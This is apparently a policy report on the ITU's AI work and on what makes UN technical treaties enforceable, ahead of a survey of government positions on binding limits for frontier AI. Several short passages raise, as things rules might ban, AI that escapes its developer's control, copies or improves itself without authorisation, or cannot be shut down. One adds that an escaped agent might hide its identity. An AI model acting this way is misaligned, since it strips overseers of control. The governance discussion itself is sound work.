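The second and third duties are stronger than the treaty's clause on network security, under which states need only "endeavour". But all three cover only AI in the international telecom network. They would not cover a chatbot that helped someone design a pathogen, or a model that escaped its developer's control unless it was running part of a phone network.

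The duties could still have unintentionally covered frontier models. If an operator used one to diagnose faults on its international links, the first duty would have called for disclosure of the model's training data and architecture, which the companies selling access to the leading closed models keep largely secret. The operator's government might have had no power over the developer, which could be abroad and is probably not a telecom operator. In practice, the government could have done little more than tell its own operators which models to avoid.

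The limit on "full autonomous control" is also hard to apply, because Hill did not say how much automation would be too much, or whether having an engineer who could shut the system off would be enough. Routers already redirect traffic around a broken cable without human approval, and an ITU standard from February 2020 offers a framework for grading how "intelligent" a network is.

### The arguments and the result

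Hill (2023) wrote *Use of AI in International Telecommunication Services* a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Hill claimed that a dominant software company, evidently Microsoft, had in effect gained control of OpenAI. Because that company's operating system runs on computers throughout the telecom network, Hill argued, AI hidden inside it might, for example, cut off communications to limit global warming or disinformation. Microsoft did not take control of OpenAI, and the examples are far-fetched, but the dependence on one company's software is real. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

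The same paper made a better argument when it cited the EU's AI Act, on which negotiators had just reached a deal. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, and it requires human oversight of such systems. Hill was therefore asking ITU members for something close to what the EU would require at home, although the Act does not make companies publish the architecture of their models. Hill also cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

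Hill (2024), in *AI Treaty*, cited the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It had just opened for signature an AI treaty with duties on transparency and accountability. Hill inferred that all 46 members thought treaty rules on AI were appropriate. This goes too far, because opening a treaty for signature commits nobody. The eight European governments that told the Expert Group in January 2026 that there was no consensus on the future of the ITRs all belong to the Council of Europe. The example therefore also works against Hill in one respect, since these governments showed no interest in using the ITRs to regulate AI even though their organisation had negotiated an AI treaty.

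The 2025 paper relied on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal by more than 300 public figures for an international agreement on AI by the end of 2026. Hill called the three duties consistent with the appeal's examples. One example, a ban on AI that passes itself off as human, resembles Hill's transparency duty. Two others would prohibit AI that can copy or improve itself without authorisation, and AI that people cannot shut down. Hill's text covers neither, except perhaps inside a telecom network.

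Some members supported the proposal at the Expert Group's last meeting, in January 2026. According to ITU's report on the meeting, they said that AI was becoming part of routing, traffic management and service delivery, with effects across borders, and they wanted the group's final report to mention Hill's text. Others replied that the proposal was outside the group's terms of reference and that the red lines appeal does not mention the ITRs. The group "noted" the paper, as it did every other paper it discussed that day, including those from the United States and the Europeans.

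The terms of reference allowed the group to consider emerging issues that might affect the treaty, which weakens the objection based on them. In ITU's final report, AI is one of about twenty subjects that some members wanted a revised treaty to address, along with spam, taxation and falling revenue from phone calls. Hill's wording appears only in the annex, in a statement under Hill's name. Russia had also wanted AI in the treaty, but the report does not show any government adopting Hill's text as its own. A government would have had to do that at a treaty conference, because only states can submit proposals there.

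This was a limited test of whether the ITU could make binding AI rules, because Hill asked a group that had no power to change the treaty. Even so, the group's members disagreed about whether they should be discussing AI rules at all.

### Resolution 214

The ITU's official work on AI rests on Resolutions. Members first tried to agree on one at the 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference, also held in Dubai, but failed. The working documents there included ITU's *Proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Members adopted a Resolution four years later. Its label, "Bucharest, 2022", lacks the "Rev." that the ITU adds to revised texts, so there was no earlier version.

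ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), usually known as Resolution 214, gives the ITU two tasks, both "within its mandate and core competencies". They are to keep working on AI related to telecoms, for example by studying how AI can make networks more efficient, and to encourage the kind of networks that AI needs. The resolution acknowledges that other bodies, including UNESCO and the OECD, are already writing AI principles and standards, and it does not ask the ITU to write general principles of its own. It does not use the words "safety" or "risk", and the closest it comes is two references to "challenges".

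Much of this narrowness comes from the drafting. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a commentary by the telecom consultant Anthony Rutkowski, traces the text to a proposal from the United States and Canada and another from European administrations. Most of these governments had declined to sign the Dubai treaty ten years earlier. The title of the European draft, CEPT's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Support of Telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), already tied AI to telecoms. Writing the first drafts gave these governments a good chance of keeping the ITU out of general AI policy. USCIB (2022), a US business association, named AI among the subjects of "keen interest" to its members at the conference and said that business supported many of the Resolutions.

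Later attempts to widen the work had little visible effect. In June 2024 the ITU Council received a draft resolution to create an ad hoc group on AI within one of its working groups (ITU, *Proposed draft new Resolution*, 2024). The Secretary-General's long March 2026 report on the ITU's AI work does not mention such a group, which suggests the Council never created it.

The standards assembly in New Delhi adopted eight new Resolutions in October 2024, according to ITU's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024). One of them, Resolution 101, covers standards for AI that supports telecoms, so it follows the approach of Resolution 214.

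The development conference in Baku adopted another AI Resolution in November 2025. Egypt proposed it and negotiated with regional groups that had concerns. The Resolution instructs the ITU's development sector to provide technical assistance and training, mainly for developing countries. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* (2025) calls the result a "binding recommendation", but ITU Resolutions do not bind states.

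A proposal by Asia-Pacific governments was more ambitious, though it concerned only AI in telecoms. The title of APT's *New Res (AI)*, on the regional group's coordination site for the Baku conference, calls for standards "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness". A Chinese delegate led the work, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. The draft that delegates were revising near the end of the conference had a plainer title, ITU's *New resolution on AI Technologies in Telecommunication Development* (2025).

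### The American proposal in Doha

Six proposals to amend Resolution 214 reached the Doha conference in November 2026. Rutkowski described five of them as modest. Those five came from the African states, the Arab states, Europe, Australia, and a group consisting of China, India and Viet Nam.

The sixth, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. The new term was Trump's idea. In September, ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) reported that the State Department had ordered diplomats in its international organisations bureau to use it in all communications. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so the change would have made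 a Resolution about network software hard to understand.

The prohibition would have had more practical effect, because a broad ban could have ended the ITU's existing work on AI. The ITU runs a course on AI governance in which officials draft five-year plans for their countries, and participants from 33 countries attended the first session in October 2025. It also helps governments with national AI strategies, publishes guidance for regulators and shares the secretariat of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

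Delegates in Doha reached a consensus on AI, but the revised text was not public in early December. According to Gibson's article, which closely follows the ITU's announcement, members agreed to promote "secure and interoperable" use of AI, support standards that make communications more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries acquire AI skills. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported that governments had agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI.

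The aims resemble those in the 2022 text, except that security is new. The announcement also uses the term "AI", which suggests that the American name change failed, although the ITU's press office may just have kept its usual vocabulary. The outcome of the proposed ban is less clear. A complete ban seems unlikely if members agreed to expand the work, but they could have expanded standards and training while dropping ethics.

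### What the standards cover

The ITU counted more than 470 AI standards and related publications, either published or in development, in ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Most of the work takes place in the study groups of the standardisation sector:

| Study group | Examples of its AI work |
|---|---|
| 2 | Tools for running and maintaining networks with AI |
| 5 | Measuring the environmental impact of AI systems |
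| 11 | Testing and optimising networks with AI, and ways of monitoring AI systems |
| 12 | Using machine learning to predict the quality of calls and other services |
| 13 | AI in future networks, including generative AI and communication between AI agents |
| 17 | Security threats to AI agents, and ways of establishing an agent's identity |
| 20 | AI in "smart" cities |
| 21 | Image compression, multimedia and robots |

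A typical example is Recommendation Y.3172, approved in June 2019, which describes how an operator can build machine learning into a 5G network. It sets out the components needed to collect network data, run a model on it and apply the results. It also describes a separate "sandbox" where the operator can test a model before letting it affect live traffic. The sandbox is a sensible way to protect the network from a badly trained model, but it was not designed to test whether a general-purpose model is dangerous.

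Other ITU projects have less to do with networks. The ITU has worked with other standards bodies to publish two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes, and it runs a database of more than 800 AI standards, including its own and those of three other organisations. Study Group 21 alone has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations, including one for compressing images with neural networks that it developed with ISO and IEC, the two main general standards bodies.

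### The facial-recognition standards

Companies that belong to the ITU's standardisation sector can submit draft standards to its study groups. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, from leaked documents, that Chinese members were proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. They included the telecom equipment maker ZTE, the surveillance camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom.

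The suggested uses for facial recognition included police checks on people in public places and recording when employees arrive at work. Critics said, with some justification, that texts like these were closer to policy recommendations than to technical specifications. A standard that lists police checks as a normal use can make the practice look internationally approved, whereas one that specifies an image format has little effect on policing. Companies that hoped to sell the equipment took part in the study groups, but human-rights and data-protection specialists seldom did.

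The newspaper reported that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Richard Wingfield of the civil society group Global Partners Digital said that African states tended to go along with the proposals because they lacked the resources to develop their own. Manufacturers are the other main users of the standards. A company whose cameras already meet a standard has an advantage when a government asks for compliant equipment.

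The standards probably made some sales easier, but there is little evidence that they caused a government to adopt surveillance it would otherwise have avoided. Governments had other reasons to buy Chinese cameras, including low prices and Chinese loans, and several were installing them before the drafts were finished.

The case is a reason for caution about relying on voluntary ITU standards for AI safety. Companies write these standards mainly for products they want to sell, so a standard that restricted their own products would need a sponsor with a different motive, such as a government or a customer worried about liability.

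### AI for Good

The ITU's best-known AI activity is AI for Good, a programme it has run with other UN bodies since 2017. More than 50 of them now take part. Its main event is an annual summit in Geneva. In 2025 the summit and a UN digital-policy meeting held alongside it drew over 11,000 participants from 169 countries. Start-ups compete with AI products meant to help with problems such as disease and hunger, and young people compete in a robotics challenge. The programme also has an online network of more than 55,000 members, almost daily webinars and training schemes. Under one training scheme, with money from Google's charitable arm and a foundation, the ITU plans AI clubs in schools in five African countries.

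The ITU's AI for Good initiative mostly promotes the use of AI. This is a reasonable aim for an agency that wants to help poorer countries, and it attracts ministers and companies that might not come to a meeting about regulation. But it also gives the ITU a reason to stay on good terms with those companies, which would be awkward if it later had to enforce rules against them.

The July 2026 summit took place alongside the first session of the Global Dialogue and included the launch of an AI for Good commission. The commission cannot issue binding rules, which only a conference of member states can make.

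The programme's success has still made the ITU a coordinator of AI work across the UN. It leads a working group of more than 60 UN bodies with UNESCO, and its annual list of UN projects on AI grew from 406 in 2024 to 729 in 2025. Few of the ITU's own projects concern dangerous models. In November 2026, for instance, it launched a pledge on AI and climate action with the presidency of the COP31 climate conference (O'Grady, 2026, *ITU and COP31 launch effort to advance climate-conscious AI*).

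### How much of it concerns frontier models?

Very little of the ITU's AI work concerns the safety of frontier models. Its March 2026 report describes no work on testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, limiting what developers may train, or requiring them to report dangerous behaviour. The only reference to anything like a future frontier system is a mention that an academic advisory body was preparing a report on several subjects, including artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks).

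The most relevant standards are Study Group 17's on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. When an agent contacts a bank's computer, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and what it is allowed to do. A common way of identifying agents would help the bank, and would help investigators trace an agent that caused damage. Frontier models power many of the most capable agents, so these standards could become a useful part of a safety regime. But a reliable identity does not show whether the model behind the agent will behave well, and an agent that had escaped its developer's control might not identify itself.

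Study Group 11's methods for monitoring AI systems and Study Group 13's planned benchmark for generative AI in telecoms might also be useful. They are meant to test whether AI works well in a network, though, so a model could score highly and still be dangerous elsewhere.

The ITU could in principle write a standard on testing AI models without many AI specialists of its own, because it relies on engineers sent by its members, but the leading developers would have to take part. Checking whether companies complied would require a much larger staff. In its 2025 review, the ITU counted just over 40 employees working on AI, and most of that work is unrelated to safety testing. By March 2026 it was asking for more money to sustain and expand its AI work.

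## When do UN technical agencies succeed in making binding rules?

The ITU's members could not agree on the ITRs, but under the same voting rules they have kept another binding treaty working for more than a century. UN agencies for aviation, shipping, health and nuclear energy have also made or enforced binding rules, with mixed results. Rules tend to hold where a state loses something it needs by staying outside, where others can detect a breach without that state's help, and where the most powerful states involved accept the rule. An agency's formal power to bind its members seems to matter much less.

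### The Radio Regulations

The Radio Regulations divide the radio spectrum into bands and set which services, such as broadcasting, air navigation or satellite links, may use each band. ITU's *Administrative Regulations Collection* dates them to 1906. World conferences revise them every three or four years, normally by consensus. The latest revision came from a 2023 conference, also held in Dubai, and took effect on 1 January 2025. ITU (2024) described the revision as a four-year process that ended in four weeks of negotiations. The next conference meets in Shanghai in October and November 2027.

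No revision of the Radio Regulations has split the ITU's membership the way the 2012 ITRs did, even though a state can legally refuse a revision as easily as 55 states refused to sign the ITRs. The same rule on consent covers both treaties. States can also make reservations, and many footnotes in the Regulations let named countries use a band for other purposes.

Whether an agency succeeds depends on what states get in return for following its rules. When a company wants to launch a communications satellite, its government files the plan with the ITU, which publishes it. Other governments check whether the satellite would disturb their own systems and, if so, negotiate changes. The ITU then enters the frequency in its Master International Frequency Register, which gives it what SatNews (2026), a trade publication, calls "international recognition". Article 45 of the ITU Constitution forbids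 stations to cause harmful interference to other countries' services that follow the Radio Regulations. A state that ignored these regulations would therefore lose legal protection for its own satellites. Registration also protects an operator only if other states follow the rules, so every state wants nearly all the others in the system.

Governments work hard to keep their registrations. An operator generally has seven years from the first filing to start using a satellite frequency, and can lose its place if it misses the deadline. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) lists nine requests for more time, from seven governments including Japan, the United Kingdom and Iran. The Board's twelve elected members decide these requests and do not grant them automatically. In July 2026 a SatNews headline reported a refusal (*ITU Rejects Globalstar Extension Request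 for French-Licensed HIBLEO Fleet*). ITU staff struggle to keep up with demand, and in March 2026 they were taking 14 months to publish requests for satellite coordination, against a limit of four.

Governments that want nothing more to do with the ITRs still take the Radio Regulations seriously. The Council of the European Union position that opposes revising the ITRs also stresses that all parties must comply with the Radio Regulations. *U.S. Finalizes Spectrum Positions Early for WRC* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the United States settled its positions early for the radio conference in Shanghai and wants to spread American rules for sharing satellite spectrum. *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27* (Kane and Scherer, 2026), a Washington think tank report, explains that many countries copy the ITU's radio rules straight into their own law, so a strict limit adopted in Shanghai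 could restrict American satellite companies in markets around the world.

### Where the radio rules fail

Breaches are usually easy to notice because somebody's receiver stops working, and engineers can often trace the interfering signal to its source. Bloomberg (2024) reported that the Board had traced interference with European satellites to places including Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. The Board told Russia to stop the interference immediately.

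Russia kept jamming satellite navigation although the Board urged it to stop at one meeting after another, according to the decisions collected in ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*. In 2025 the Board noted that Russia was causing the interference deliberately to protect its infrastructure, and said that a war between two countries could not excuse endangering lives in other countries. By March 2026 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were reporting more interference with mobile phone networks as well as navigation.

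The Board can publish its findings, arrange meetings and urge a government to comply, but it cannot punish one. This was enough with Israel, whose jamming had affected Jordan and Egypt. After meetings in July 2025, Israel promised to transmit only against imminent threats and for no more than 15 minutes at a time, and the Board later recorded no further complaints. These measures have not stopped Italy's FM radio stations from disturbing broadcasts in neighbouring countries. Most of the neighbours that reported to the Board in early 2026 saw little progress, though Italy has no military reason for the interference.

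The rules also prevent interference between signals better than they protect a government's control over who transmits to its people. In October 2023, Space Intel Report reported that international regulators had asked the United States and Norway to disable the satellite Internet service Starlink in Iran. The dispute was still on the Board's agenda in March 2026. The Radio Regulations have settled it no better than the ITRs settled a similar argument in Dubai over national control of networks.

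### Coordination and restraint

Most of the Radio Regulations are coordination rules, which each state gains by following as long as others do too. The ban on jamming, however, is a restraint rule. Each state wants the others to obey it, but can gain by breaking it while they comply.

Suppose two neighbouring countries have agreed which frequencies each will use. If both keep to the plan, each gets clear broadcasts. If either strays, their signals interfere and both broadcasts suffer. A country that expects its neighbour to keep to the plan does best by keeping to it too, so no one has to enforce the agreement.

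Now suppose the two countries have agreed that their ships will burn cleaner but more expensive fuel. If both comply, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 2. If only one complies, it pays for the fuel and loses trade to its rival, so it gets 1 while the rival gets 4. Each country gets one more point by cheating, whether the other complies (4 instead of 3) or cheats (2 instead of 1). Both therefore cheat and get 2 points each, although they could have had 3.

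A penalty can change the result. If a cheat is caught with probability p and then loses L points, complying is the better choice when p × L is greater than the one point that cheating gains. If inspectors catch a quarter of the cheats, the loss has to be more than 4 points, and if they catch nearly all of them, a loss slightly above 1 is enough. Better detection can make up for a weaker penalty, but a rule with no detection or no penalty does not remove the incentive to cheat.

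States still bargain hard over coordination rules because they disagree about which plan to coordinate on. In 2000 the ITU set limits to stop satellites in lower orbits from interfering with older geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. Kane and Scherer argue that these limits are stricter than necessary and hold back the newer low-orbit networks, many of which are American. Operators of geostationary satellites, which the limits protect, have reason to disagree. But both groups want some limit because neither could plan a system without one, so their governments argue within the ITU instead of leaving it.

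### Aviation standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets standards for matters such as pilot licences, runway markings and air traffic control. Its Council, a smaller body of elected states, adopts them by a two-thirds vote. A new standard takes effect unless a majority of all members register disapproval, so governments do not have to ratify it. A state that cannot or will not comply can notify ICAO of a "difference", within 60 days for changes to existing standards.

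Countries can easily opt out of ICAO standards, but doing so can be expensive. ICAO's founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, obliges states to recognise each other's aircraft and pilot certificates only when the standards behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. Other countries may therefore keep out airlines from a country with lower standards. ICAO also audits how well its members supervise their airlines and publishes summary results, while the United States and the EU make their own assessments.

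In 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand supervised its airlines, and ICAO flagged them publicly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and that December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred its airlines from starting new American routes. Thailand reorganised its aviation regulator and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025. Foreign governments, not ICAO, imposed these penalties, and they did so to protect their own passengers.

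The standards have a good record. In 2023 airlines operated about 37 million flights without a fatal accident involving a passenger jet. Much of this safety comes from better aircraft and engines, but they would be harder to use worldwide if each country had its own procedures for pilots and controllers.

ICAO has had much less success in restraining armed states. Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Nearly eleven years later, in May 2025, the ICAO Council found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations. Russia denies responsibility, and the finding had no visible effect on its conduct. A country can protect itself from unsafe airlines by barring them, but refusing flights from Moscow would not protect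 it from missiles.

### Ship safety and port inspections

Many shipping rules are restraint rules. An owner who skimps on maintenance or lifeboats can charge less than one who does not, and can register the ship in a country that checks very little. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, most of it for foreign owners.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, overcame part of this problem by changing how its treaties are amended. Its early conventions required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment before it took effect, and some amendments never did. The 1974 convention on safety at sea introduced tacit acceptance, under which an amendment to its technical rules takes effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the parties object, or objectors control at least half of world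 merchant tonnage. A state that objects is exempt from the amendment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IMO used this procedure to adopt security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and they took effect in July 2004.

Port inspections make shipping rules difficult to escape. European port authorities have coordinated their inspections since 1982, and other regions later did the same. Inspectors can hold a ship until its owner repairs the defects, and every day in port costs the owner money. They apply the same standards to ships from countries that have not joined the convention, so shipowners gain no competitive advantage by registering there. Total losses of large ships have fallen from more than 200 a year in the early 1990s to about 30, though better navigation equipment and weather forecasts also helped.

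The system has also enforced a costly environmental rule, the 2020 cut in the worldwide limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. Inspectors could examine fuel records and take samples. Ships without exhaust-cleaning equipment were also banned from carrying high-sulphur fuel in their tanks, which made cheating harder to hide. Most ships complied by buying cleaner fuel or installing the equipment.

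Inspections work only if port authorities are willing to carry them out. Hundreds of old tankers now carry oil for countries under sanctions, mainly Russia and Iran. Many sail under false or frequently changed flags and with doubtful insurance, and they avoid ports with strict inspections. A country that wants cheap oil has little reason to detain the ship that delivers it.

### The net-zero framework

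Shipping's greenhouse gas rules show how a proposal can fail even in an agency with the right procedures. In April 2025, the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would have required ships to cut their emissions per unit of energy to meet two sets of targets, one stricter than the other. Ships that missed the targets would have had to buy "remedial units", initially at $100 or $380 per tonne of excess emissions, depending on which target they missed. The money would have gone to a fund, partly to help developing countries make their shipping cleaner.

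Formal adoption needed the votes of two-thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting. Before the meeting in October 2025, the United States threatened supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and other penalties. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

A year later, most of the states that spoke at talks in November 2026 still backed the framework's basic design, according to University College London researchers cited in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). But Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that some delegations had begun to argue that mandatory payments fall outside the treaty annex the framework would amend.

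The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for a vote on adoption, but used the day to continue its ordinary committee meeting, which ended without a vote. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) counts this as the second deferral. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said members were looking for a compromise, and that forcing a decision could make it harder to agree on the guidelines and certification the rules would need.

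Members agreed on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The new rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than originally planned, and ships would have to start complying in 2030. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) found that the outline replaces the two lines with a single one that splits at an unspecified later date, and leaves the targets undecided. Companies that miss a target could invest in clean-shipping projects and earn a return, so they might profit from missing it. Tonga's delegation warned that the outline only postponed the main arguments until the next session.

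The sulphur limit and the Net-Zero Framework share an agency, a treaty annex, an amendment procedure and a system of port inspections, so none of these explains why the limit succeeded and the framework stalled. The framework would have cost much more over time and created a large international fund. The United States supported the sulphur limit but led the opposition to the framework.

Port inspections may even have made opposition to the framework fiercer. If it had been adopted, the United States could have objected and stayed legally outside it, as many governments stayed outside the 2012 ITRs. But American ships would still have had to meet its requirements in foreign ports, because inspectors apply the same requirements to ships from countries that opt out. Opponents therefore had good reason to prevent its adoption. Governments could refuse the ITRs with little consequence, which is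 probably one reason opponents let a majority adopt them.

### The health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) has one of the strongest rule-making procedures in the UN system. Its assembly can adopt health regulations by a simple majority, and they bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. The current version, the International Health Regulations of 2005, covers 196 states. These states must report an event within 24 hours of assessing it as a potential international emergency, and must maintain the laboratories and surveillance needed to detect such events. Amendments adopted in 2024 took effect in September 2025, but the United States rejected them in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

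Compliance with the International Health Regulations has been poor. Only about a fifth of states said they had built the required capacities by the original deadline in 2012. The WHO can use press reports and other unofficial sources to ask a government about an outbreak, but it cannot send inspectors without permission. A WHO-led team studying the origins of Covid-19 did not reach Wuhan until January 2021, a year after the outbreak there became public.

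A government that reports promptly may even suffer for it. In November 2021 South Africa reported the Omicron variant, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. Early reporting benefits the world, but much of the harm falls on the country that reports. The regulations ask other states to avoid unnecessary restrictions on travel and trade, but no one enforces that request either. Governments also know that the WHO cannot fine them for reporting late or close other countries' ports to them.

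The Pandemic Agreement tries to offer countries something in exchange for sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. Participating manufacturers would set aside 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments for the WHO to distribute, at least half of that as donations. This could give poorer countries a reason to share quickly, if they trusted the companies to deliver.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement does not bind anyone yet. WHO's assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding, but governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, reported that talks in September ended without consensus. Negotiators were still working on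 which pathogens to cover, what a country must do when it finds one, and which laboratories and databases would take part. The talks continued in November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, a year later than first planned.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, but the main rule its inspectors check comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires every other party to forgo them and accept IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material.

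The other parties declare what they have, and inspectors compare the records with the nuclear material itself, install cameras and seals, and take samples that can reveal undeclared work. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that is an amount containing 25 kg of U-235. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while passing its routine inspections. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. It is voluntary, and around 140 states have brought it into force.

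A state can stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as India, Israel and Pakistan did, or leave with three months' notice. Outsiders have trouble buying reactors and fuel, because the main suppliers generally require full safeguards. The suppliers made an exception for India in 2008, with strong American support, so a country that is important enough can negotiate an exemption. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite heavy sanctions. When the IAEA's board finds a state in breach, it can report the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

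Nuclear weapons have still spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Inspections were only part of the reason. American security guarantees persuaded countries such as West Germany and Japan that they did not need a bomb, and Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes.

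IAEA inspections depend on a state's cooperation, as Iran shows. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into them since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the agency's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran can verify what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes, the stock included about 440 kg enriched to 60%, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. Iran told the agency that monitoring talks could not go ahead while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Inspectors have detected that material is missing, and roughly how much, but they cannot find it without access.

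### What separates success from failure

| Rules | Main type | How a state opts out | What it loses outside | How others detect a breach | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Regulations | Coordination | Withholds consent or makes a reservation | Protection for its own signals | Receivers fail, and engineers locate the source | Strong, except on jamming |
| 2012 ITRs | Mostly loose duties to "endeavour" | Does not sign | Almost nothing | Complaints between governments | Two versions in force |
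| Aviation standards | Coordination and safety | Files a difference | Possibly foreign routes for its airlines | Audits by ICAO and other governments | Strong |
| Ship safety and sulphur rules | Restraint | Objects by a deadline | Little relief, since foreign ports still apply the rules | Port inspections | Good, but sanctioned tankers avoid strict ports |
| Net-Zero Framework | Restraint | Would object by a deadline | Little relief, for the same reason | Fuel records and port inspections | Not adopted |
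| Health regulations | Restraint, mainly on hiding outbreaks | Rejects by a deadline | Very little | The state's own reports, press and other sources | Weak compliance |
| Pandemic Agreement | Exchange of samples for medicines | Does not ratify | Possibly a share of medicines | Not settled | Not in force |
| Nuclear safeguards | Restraint | Never joins, or leaves with notice | Nuclear supplies, and often good relations with major powers | Inspections, sampling and intelligence | Few new nuclear states, but no answer to a determined one |

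Four conditions account for most of the differences:

- Staying outside costs a state something it needs, and other states or companies impose that cost while looking after their own interests.
- Others can detect a breach without help from the state that commits it.
- The states with the most power over the activity want the rule, or at least do not fight it.
- The rule updates by default, so that it does not have to wait for each government to act.

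Coordination rules can succeed with little more than the first condition, because a state that departs from the plan harms itself. Restraint rules appear to need the first three together. The sulphur limit had all three, while the Net-Zero Framework lacked American consent. States lose little by staying outside the health regulations, and breaches are hard to detect. Jamming is very easy to detect, but Russia loses little by ignoring the Board and thinks it has a strong military reason to continue.

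The fourth condition helps a rule that already has support but cannot create that support. The health regulations, for example, bind states by default but have a worse record than the Radio Regulations, which require each state's consent. Tacit acceptance would not have saved the 2012 ITRs, because the governments that stayed out would have had good reason to object in time.

Eight sets of rules are a small sample, and governments tend to give technical agencies subjects they already expect to agree on, so the successes may make the agencies look more capable than they are. Comparisons within a single agency are more reliable, because its members and procedures stay much the same. Results differed between the ITU's two treaties, between ICAO's technical standards and its ban on attacking civil aircraft, and between the IMO's sulphur and carbon rules.

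Nuclear safeguards are the closest example of a working limit on a capability that governments consider vital to their security. The United States and the Soviet Union, then the two strongest military powers, negotiated that limit with each other before taking it to other states, and they exempted their own arsenals.

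## Where do governments stand on binding rules for frontier AI?

Governments have not agreed on any international limit on frontier AI, and the two countries with most of the leading developers disagree about regulation. The United States rejects global rules. China supports them in general terms, but the organisation it founded in July 2026 is meant more to promote cooperation than to restrict AI. Another 21 countries, including Germany, Canada and Australia, asked in September 2026 for mandatory testing and possibly a new international body.

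### The call for red lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, organisers launched the red lines appeal that Hill cited to the Expert Group. They gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree. The campaign's press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), describes red lines as "do-not-cross" limits. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Jackson (2025) pointed out in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an earlier, vaguer warning about AI risk but not this appeal.

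Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign. Their website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, gives examples of red lines without endorsing a particular list. Some would ban uses of AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and others would ban types of AI system, such as those that help people build weapons of mass destruction.

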